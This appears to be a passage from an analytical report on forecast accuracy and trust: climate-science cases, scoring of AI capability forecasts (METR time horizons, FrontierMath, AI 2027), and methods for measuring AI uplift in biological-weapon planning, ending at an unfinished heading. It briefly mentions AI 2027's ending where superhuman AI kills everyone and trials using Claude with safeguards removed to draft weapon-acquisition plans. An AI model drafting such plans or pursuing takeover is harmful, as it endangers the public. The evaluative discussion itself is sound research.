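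One survey on predictions of sea-level rise suggests that the way scientists express uncertainty affects how much people trust them. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 1,174 American adults (Stanford University, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 2019). Some read that scientists expected the oceans to rise about four feet in a century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. Adding this range raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people who read the range also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

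Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among those who read this after the full range, high trust was 4.9 points below the level for the single estimate and nearly 13 points below the level for the range alone. Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the storm statement made no difference to people who had read only the single estimate, or the estimate with a worst case. It's hard to see why admitting ignorance should hurt only the scientists who had been most open. This pattern comes from one survey, taken in 2013, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about the range.

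*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared admitting uncertainty with not mentioning it. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments found no effect individually. The seven studies without major methodological flaws gave the same result. Admitting uncertainty could still raise trust for some people and lower it for others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that people dislike hearing doubts about evidence that agrees with what they already think.

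Reporting disagreement among experts can damage trust more than admitting gaps in knowledge. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found across 43 articles that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it (d = −0.12). An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), cites work in which people trusted a source less when experts were evenly split on whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. AI assessments can't easily avoid this loss of trust, because an honest report has to include both forecasts when specialists and superforecasters disagree, as they did in the International AI Safety Report.

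### Public trust after the e-mails and the glacier error

In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and The Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008 and another 1,001 from 24 December 2009 into the first days of January 2010, about a month after climate scientists' hacked e-mails reached the mainstream news. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell by nine points, to 74%. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

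Only 29% of American adults said they had heard of the e-mails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the news about them at least a little. Of those who followed the news, 53% said they now trusted climate scientists less, 43% reported no change and 5% trusted them more. About 13% of all adults therefore said the e-mails had reduced their trust.

Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. The best predictor of lost trust was an individualist outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action on climate. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that the e-mails mainly affected people who were already inclined to doubt global warming. Some of them may have been reporting distrust they felt before the story broke, since the survey relied on people's own accounts of what had changed their minds.

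The e-mails can't explain the whole decline, because other polls had found belief in global warming falling months earlier. Unemployment had risen sharply, which tends to reduce concern about the environment. American newspapers' coverage of climate had dropped to about a third of its 2007 peak before the Copenhagen summit briefly revived it. December 2009 was also unusually cold and snowy in much of the country.

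This survey is of little use for judging the effect of the glacier error. The researchers finished their interviews before *The Sunday Times* took up the story in mid-January, and they asked only about the e-mails. Their next figures are from May 2011, when 76% of Americans trusted scientists on global warming and 64% thought it was happening. Trust didn't fall further over those 16 months, as it might have if the glacier error had done lasting harm to the IPCC's cause among ordinary Americans. But official inquiries cleared the scientists behind the e-mails in the same period, so a recovery from that scandal could have hidden damage from the glacier error.

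William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied both events using records of Google searches from 2004 to 2013. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) reports their main results. Searches for "climategate", the popular name for the e-mail affair, halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. News of the golfer Tiger Woods's affairs faded at the same speed. Searches for "global warming hoax", which the researchers used as a sign of scepticism, were more common in the year before the two events than in the year after.

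*What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (Hope, 2014) reports that the glacier story caused a smaller spike in searches than the e-mails did. But the two effects are hard to separate because the stories broke within about two months of each other, the same critics used both against the same scientists, and somebody who searched for "global warming hoax" in February 2010 could have had either in mind.

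Anderegg told Kelly that permanent damage to public trust was "just not true". The search data cannot support that claim, because searches measure attention rather than trust. A person who looks up "global warming hoax" may want evidence of fraud or a rebuttal, and someone whose trust has collapsed may never search at all. Goldsmith was more cautious when Hope asked him, and the published study acknowledges that its data cannot show changes of opinion. The surveys are better evidence of such changes, and they point to a modest loss of trust among a minority.

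A small group kept the e-mail story going long after the public had lost interest. In DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky expected some people to be spinning theories from the e-mails 30 years later. Politicians had also reacted, as in the Dutch parliament's resolution. Polls that show little lasting harm among the public are only partly reassuring, because a body that writes for governments depends more on the opinion of ministers and legislators than on that of the general public, and none of these surveys reported their views separately.

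### Dated catastrophes that did not arrive

The events of 2009 and 2010 were both single shocks. A long run of failures might do more harm, since readers can excuse one miss as bad luck. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined forecasts of catastrophe from climate change in *Apocalypse now?*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of their work, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 such forecasts, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and the dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed without the catastrophe by the end of 2020.

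About 43% of the 79 forecasts didn't mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty also produced more search results. The forecasts the public was most likely to see were therefore disproportionately overconfident ones, often from people with no scientific training, but scientists shared in any loss of trust.

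Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it an average of 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck read this as a disaster that is always about 20 years off. But individual forecasts varied a good deal. Only 11 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have lapsed by the end of 2020, which means more than half of these predicted a catastrophe within 20 years.

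The count is weak evidence of how good climate forecasts are in general. Rode and Fischbeck chose only forecasts of catastrophe, and as they point out, people can observe such a forecast only when it fails. A collection that included forecasts of temperature or sea level would have a different record. Some of the 79 forecasts were also conditional. The then Prince Charles, a serial failed forecaster according to the university's account, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if the world did not act. If he meant that by a certain date it would be too late to prevent a collapse, the warning could still be right even if nothing visible had happened by then, but many readers will have counted it as a miss.

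Fischbeck compares the effect to the boy who cried wolf and says that after many failures he might not take the next forecast seriously. This fear is reasonable, but the two researchers counted forecasts and search results and did not measure trust. In 2011, after a number of these dates had passed, American trust in scientists on global warming still stood at 76%. The failed forecasts could still have slowly reduced trust, which might otherwise have been higher.

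### From one claim to the rest of a report

The glacier case raises the question of whether one false claim makes readers doubt the rest of a report, which the experiments leave largely unanswered. Researchers would have to give people a report with several separate claims, tell some of them that one claim had failed, and then ask everyone how far they believed the others. None of these studies did this. Jenkins and colleagues came closest when they moved the volcano story forward two years and had the same expert repeat the same forecast, but this involved only one expert on one subject. The meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026 instead examine what happens when a source admits uncertainty.

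Some of the results hint at how far distrust spreads after an error, but they point in different directions. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a figure less without trusting its source less. If they reacted the same way to an error, the harm would be limited to the failed forecast. But 64% of the Americans who had followed the e-mail story rejected the statement that nothing in the e-mails contradicted the conclusion that the world is warming, extending their doubt from a few scientists' private messages to the central claim of the whole field. However, the e-mails brought accusations of dishonesty, and people may reasonably generalise further from a lie than from a failed forecast.

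The experiments may also overstate how much one failed forecast damages trust in an established organization. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, credibility averaged 5.5 out of 10 for advisers whose forecast came true and 2.6 for those whose forecast failed. The participants knew almost nothing else about the adviser, so they had to judge almost entirely from one outcome. Someone who has used an assessment for years has other evidence to weigh against a failed forecast. Most people who read about that assessment in a newspaper lack this evidence, so their position is much closer to that of the participants.

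How far doubt spreads may also depend on how the claims are connected. Rode and Fischbeck argue that when scientists tie a solid finding to a dramatic consequence, people who see that the consequence hasn't arrived may stop believing the science behind it. An AI report, for example, might pair a measured rise in what models can do with a forecast of mass unemployment by a given year. If the jobs were still there that year, readers might conclude that the measurements were wrong too, although the forecast could have failed just as easily because employers were slow to adopt the technology.

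## Forecasts of AI capabilities: dates missed early and late

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report gave dates for what AI would be able to do in software and mathematics. AI has since advanced fast enough in both that readers can already check these predictions, years before most of the dates arrive.

### From a time horizon to a date

The software dates are based on the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time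 horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the system has to succeed more often.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon, which is often misread, refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a freelancer or a new hire, and somebody who knew the project might need much less.

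A time horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches a length *H* after *d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months. Bengio and colleagues based their projection of multi-day software tasks by 2030 on a starting horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of seven months, both from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The same trend gave hours-long projects by 2027–2028. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table applies both rates to the same 30 minutes, starting from the end of 2025. For example, a 16-hour task is five doublings away, which takes 35 months at the slower rate and 18 at the faster one.

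| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | August 2026 | April 2026 |
| 3 hours | July 2027 | October 2026 |
| 8 hours (one working day) | May 2028 | March 2027 |
| 16 hours (two working days) | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours (one working week) | September 2029 | November 2027 |

The horizon grew faster than the safety report projected. The writer Benjamin Todd, who has scored a range of AI forecasts including his own, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. That is about 15 months earlier than the seven-month rate implied and six months earlier than the faster rate implied. By then METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

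METR's November figure for the best public models, 27 hours, can't be compared directly with the safety report's 30 minutes because it uses a 50% success rate and new, harder tasks. Bengio and colleagues also estimated that the best systems of 2025 could manage just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to somewhat over five hours at 80%. The seven-month rate would have reached five hours in December 2027, so AI got there about a year early. Somebody who ignored the difference in success rates would conclude that the horizon had grown 54-fold since the report, but the like-for-like growth is closer to tenfold.

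Kwa and colleagues had already noted in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but the safety report used the average rate over six years. Strictly, its projection hasn't failed, because it was conditional on a trend that changed. But an official who had planned on 2027–2028 still lost a year or more of preparation time.

The choice of period affects the forecast date more than measurement errors do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by only about four months at the recent rate.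 Switching from the seven-month trend to the 3.6-month one moves the date for week-long tasks by nearly two years.

There was also a reason to expect a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The safety report's starting point was at the end of the 2-to-30-minute range, yet progress after it was faster than before.

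### Test tasks and real work

Bengio and colleagues had warned that METR's tasks were tidier than real software work and that an 80% success rate was too low for many professional uses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is far larger than most people realise. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often AI agents succeed at real tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did.

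These ratios may be too high. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that employees gave the agents may have been impossible for anyone.

A simpler comparison still shows a big gap. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of its own researchers' use of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research is thus somewhere near three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Results varied widely by task, as the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of one kind of complex coding.

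AI systems also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This gap makes it hard to judge an undated claim in the safety report: "For now, reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible." A table a few pages earlier listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including multi-day projects and mathematics problems that need novel insight.

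The claim about mathematics held for about seven months. In September 2026, OpenAI published what it presented as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a computer-checked proof found by its AI agents. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians chose in 2000 as among the most important open questions in their field.

The evidence on multi-day projects is mixed. In an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself. Two months later, its agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.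 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The safety report's sentence is still true of real work if "reliable" means what an employer would mean by it, but it is false of many well-specified tasks that take a person several hours. Nobody can say exactly when it became false for those tasks, because the report didn't define "long" or "reliable" with a number. The table made the same claims without the "for now" that would have warned later readers they might be out of date.

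### The FrontierMath forecast

One group of experts gave AI even odds of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and even odds of scoring 75% by 2030. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers of difficulty, and Bengio and colleagues described those in the forecast as "undergraduate-level".

The most striking recent score is 98% on a different tier, Tier 4, which is the hardest. It comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. Todd's figure of 94% by the same month is a better match. He doesn't name the tiers, but his series starts at 40% for the end of 2025, in line with the 40.7% that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, gives for that date. Todd made his forecasts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also produced the experts' forecast. On either measure, AI had passed the experts' 2030 level more than three years early.

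That alone doesn't prove the experts wrong, since a forecast made at even odds leaves room for AI to do better. The safety report gave only the medians, so readers can't judge how badly the experts missed without knowing how much probability they had put on a score this high this early. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most of the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026.

Todd thinks forecasters were wrong partly because they misunderstood how scores rise. Early on, moving from 2% to 4% is as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will underestimate later scores.

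### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario starts in 2025 and describes in detail how an AI company automates the work of its programmers, then of its researchers, and in 2027 builds a superhuman AI that kills everyone in one of the endings.

The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely (their mode), and their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have given over the years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved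 both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

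The move to later dates in mid-2025 came partly from a flaw in the mathematics. In June a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. titotal objected that the results therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and that the authors had given little evidence for that shape. Lifland attributes the move from 2031 to 2033 partly to corrections to the model.

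By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The press reported the change after the AI Futures Project released a new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc. and The Washington Post also covered it. The AI Futures Project complains that most of them compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median or with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, but measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, or presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

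The group accepts part of the blame because it didn't display its old medians or its new mode prominently. It also put the year in the title, and far more people saw the title than any of the probabilities.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, read the change as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time during President Trump's second term, and that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. He added that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

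A later median can't support that conclusion, because someone whose median is 2030 may still give a substantial chance to 2027 or 2028. Marcus's earlier criticism of the scenario was stronger because it didn't depend on which year the authors preferred. He had argued that any story this detailed was very unlikely to come true as written, and that the reasoning for the scenario's largest claims was thin.

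In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging over categories of prediction gives the 65% figure, while taking the median of the individual predictions gives 84%.

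By August they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI. It also had China merging its AI projects under state control, which had not happened. But the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the leading AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion.

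The August update also switched its method to uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because of doubts that any particular time horizon would mark the point at which AI could replace them. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that full automation would correspond to a factor of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. The calculation is easy to follow, but all three inputs are largely judgments, and the estimate of present uplift draws on surveys in which AI company employees rate their own speed.

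Less than three months later the forecast moved again. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the probability of reaching that speed by November at less than 4%.

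All the authors now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can outperform top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Tom Davidson, who helped write the safety report, also revised his views after reading METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concedes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, though he is less sure that automated research would lead to runaway progress.

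Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind this latest revision because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

The year 2027 hasn't begun, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast in the title of "AI 2027". Critics dismissed the forecast when the medians moved later, and its authors returned to it when the medians moved earlier again. In the 19 months after publication, Kokotajlo first moved his median later by about two and a half years. By April 2026 he had moved it about a year and a half earlier, and he moved it earlier again in November. An assessment that printed any one of these medians would have been out of date within a year, even though each revision was a reasonable response to new evidence.

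### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027* is one group's forecast, but two scoring exercises cover many more people. Epoch AI analysed the first, in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The second is Todd's review of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

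| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey, for the end of 2025** | | | |
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | close |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
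| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16bn | $30.4bn | too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | too fast |
| **Panel** | | | |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% | 94% by September 2026 | too slow |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026 | below 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | too slow |
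| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 | too slow |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 | too slow |

Of the 12 typical forecasts, eight were too slow, two were too fast and two were close. The survey's respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk, which it did.

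The count overstates how much independent evidence there is. Mathematics and revenue each appear in both exercises, and most of the panel's errors have a common cause, which makes them closer to one large miss than to eight separate ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so everybody who had hedged underestimated progress on several questions at once.

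Enthusiasm about AI seems to have helped the survey's respondents predict test scores. They forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right, while most of the panel expected less than 32% a year later. Enthusiasm helped less in predicting public concern, because the respondents apparently assumed that other people would soon find AI as important as they did. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

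In Todd's scoring, superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The largest miss came from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI did it in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to anticipate it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

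Forecasters can also be too quick to judge their own predictions. In early 2026, one forecaster predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. A month later, after a new model was measured at about 12 hours, the same forecaster's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* concluded that the prediction was too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. The new tasks make the comparison less exact, but the forecast now looks rather good.

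### Company leaders

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12 months. In September 2025, programmers across the industry were still writing much of their own code. Amodei later said that the figure was true within Anthropic, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Because the original forecast didn't say whose code it meant, critics and defenders can disagree about whether it failed outright or was just a little early.

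Anthropic made a larger forecast, also in March 2025, that is still outstanding. It told the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The September result in mathematics makes this look less far-fetched, but answers are easiest to check in mathematics, and the forecast covers most fields. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be equally hard to judge if the company again measures the result itself.

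### Which misses people remember

Several people keep public records of AI forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own dated predictions every January since 2018, and also comments on other people's. A newer website, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), links daily AI news to a graded record of forecasts and forecasters. It also keeps archived copies of its sources, so that forecasters can't quietly reword a claim after the event.

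A list of lapsed dates, unlike a record that grades every forecast, shows only the events that forecasters expected too early. It would leave out FrontierMath, for example, where AI passed the level forecast for 2030 in 2026 and journalists had no missed date to report. Rode and Fischbeck's count of failed climate forecasts had the same bias. The two scoring exercises found that forecasters tended to expect too little, too late on tests of capability, roughly the opposite of what anyone would conclude from such lists.

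Critics mostly quote forecasts that seem to have predicted progress too early. Five newspapers and magazines covered the apparent delay of *AI 2027*, and Marcus drew conclusions from it about national policy, though the predicted year was still more than 12 months away. The survey median of 2054, which was 28 years too late, mainly interests people who, like Todd, want to show that others have underestimated AI.

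The IPCC's glacier date made a danger look closer than the evidence supported. The International AI Safety Report's claims about software and mathematics have so far had the opposite effect, making new capabilities look further away than they were.

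## Claims about AI help with biological weapons

Most claims about biological weapons in AI assessments are findings, usually about how well particular people did a task with a particular AI system. A careful trial takes months to run and months more to publish, so AI companies have usually replaced the tested systems before a later study can contradict the finding. The finding remains true of the old systems but becomes a poor guide to the new ones.

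### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, usually internet search. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and *p*₀ is the share who succeed without it, uplift is either the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀.

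Whether uplift is reported as a ratio or as a difference matters when success is rare. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is a fourfold uplift, and so is going from 10% to 40%, but the first is an increase of 0.3 percentage points and the second is an increase of 30.

Ratios also jump around when few people succeed, as these invented trials show.

| Invented trial | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Difference | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
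|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people per group | 4 (10%) | 1 (2.5%) | 7.5 points | 4 | 0.5 to 34 |
| The same, with slightly different luck | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5%) | 2.5 points | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.5 |
| 400 people per group | 40 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) | 7.5 points | 4 | 2.0 to 7.9 |

The interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If *a* people succeed with AI and *b* without, in groups of *n*, a standard approximation for its two ends is the ratio divided by and multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 2/*n*)). For 4 successes against 1, that factor is about 8.6, mostly because only one person succeeded without AI. The width of the interval therefore depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

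Roughly speaking, researchers call an effect statistically significant when the interval excludes 1, the value for no effect. "AI quadrupled novices' success rate" and "AI had no significant effect" are both accurate descriptions of the trial in the top row.

The task a study used matters as much as its numbers. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study in which people tried to make a biological weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, or ask people only for answers or written plans.

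### Tests of knowledge

The best-known figure in this field is from Bengio and colleagues, who report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, involves no human helpers. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it with money from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. The consortium's *Latest from the FMF* describes 322 questions, some with photographs, about practical problems in virus research.

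The 94% is o3's percentile rank among the experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A model can outrank most experts without a high score, because the experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report used 107 such questions from a 279-question version of the test and warned against treating the results as scores on the whole test. Two models' scores on "the Virology Capabilities Test" may therefore come from different sets of questions.

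The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it measures knowledge rather than skill. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the nonprofit Active Site, compares such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well somebody drives.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with a scientific background and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (a ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert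 scores.

AI systems working alone scored higher than the novices who used them, so the trial largely measured how much of the AI's knowledge people passed on. The result is still worrying because these people could get expert-level answers without any training, but nobody in the trial had to make anything work in a laboratory.

### Trials of planning

Planning trials are closer to misuse because participants have to combine many pieces of information. Early trials found little evidence that AI helped. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, also found no statistically significant effect that year, but its participants used public versions of the models,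 which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflected the companies' safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

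The trial showed that AI helped people write better plans, a task that suits a system made to produce text, but not that they could carry the plans out. A marking scheme gives credit for each step, so a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would stop the whole project. Anthropic had made this point in March 2025 about a similar trial with an earlier model, in which even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Participants in these trials also didn't have to obtain materials, handle equipment or notice when an experiment was going wrong.

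Anthropic has since run planning trials with more skilled people. In one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, biologists with doctorates earned an average of 64% of the marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. The ratio is about 1.7, and this time the effect was significant, but the graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

### The laboratory trial

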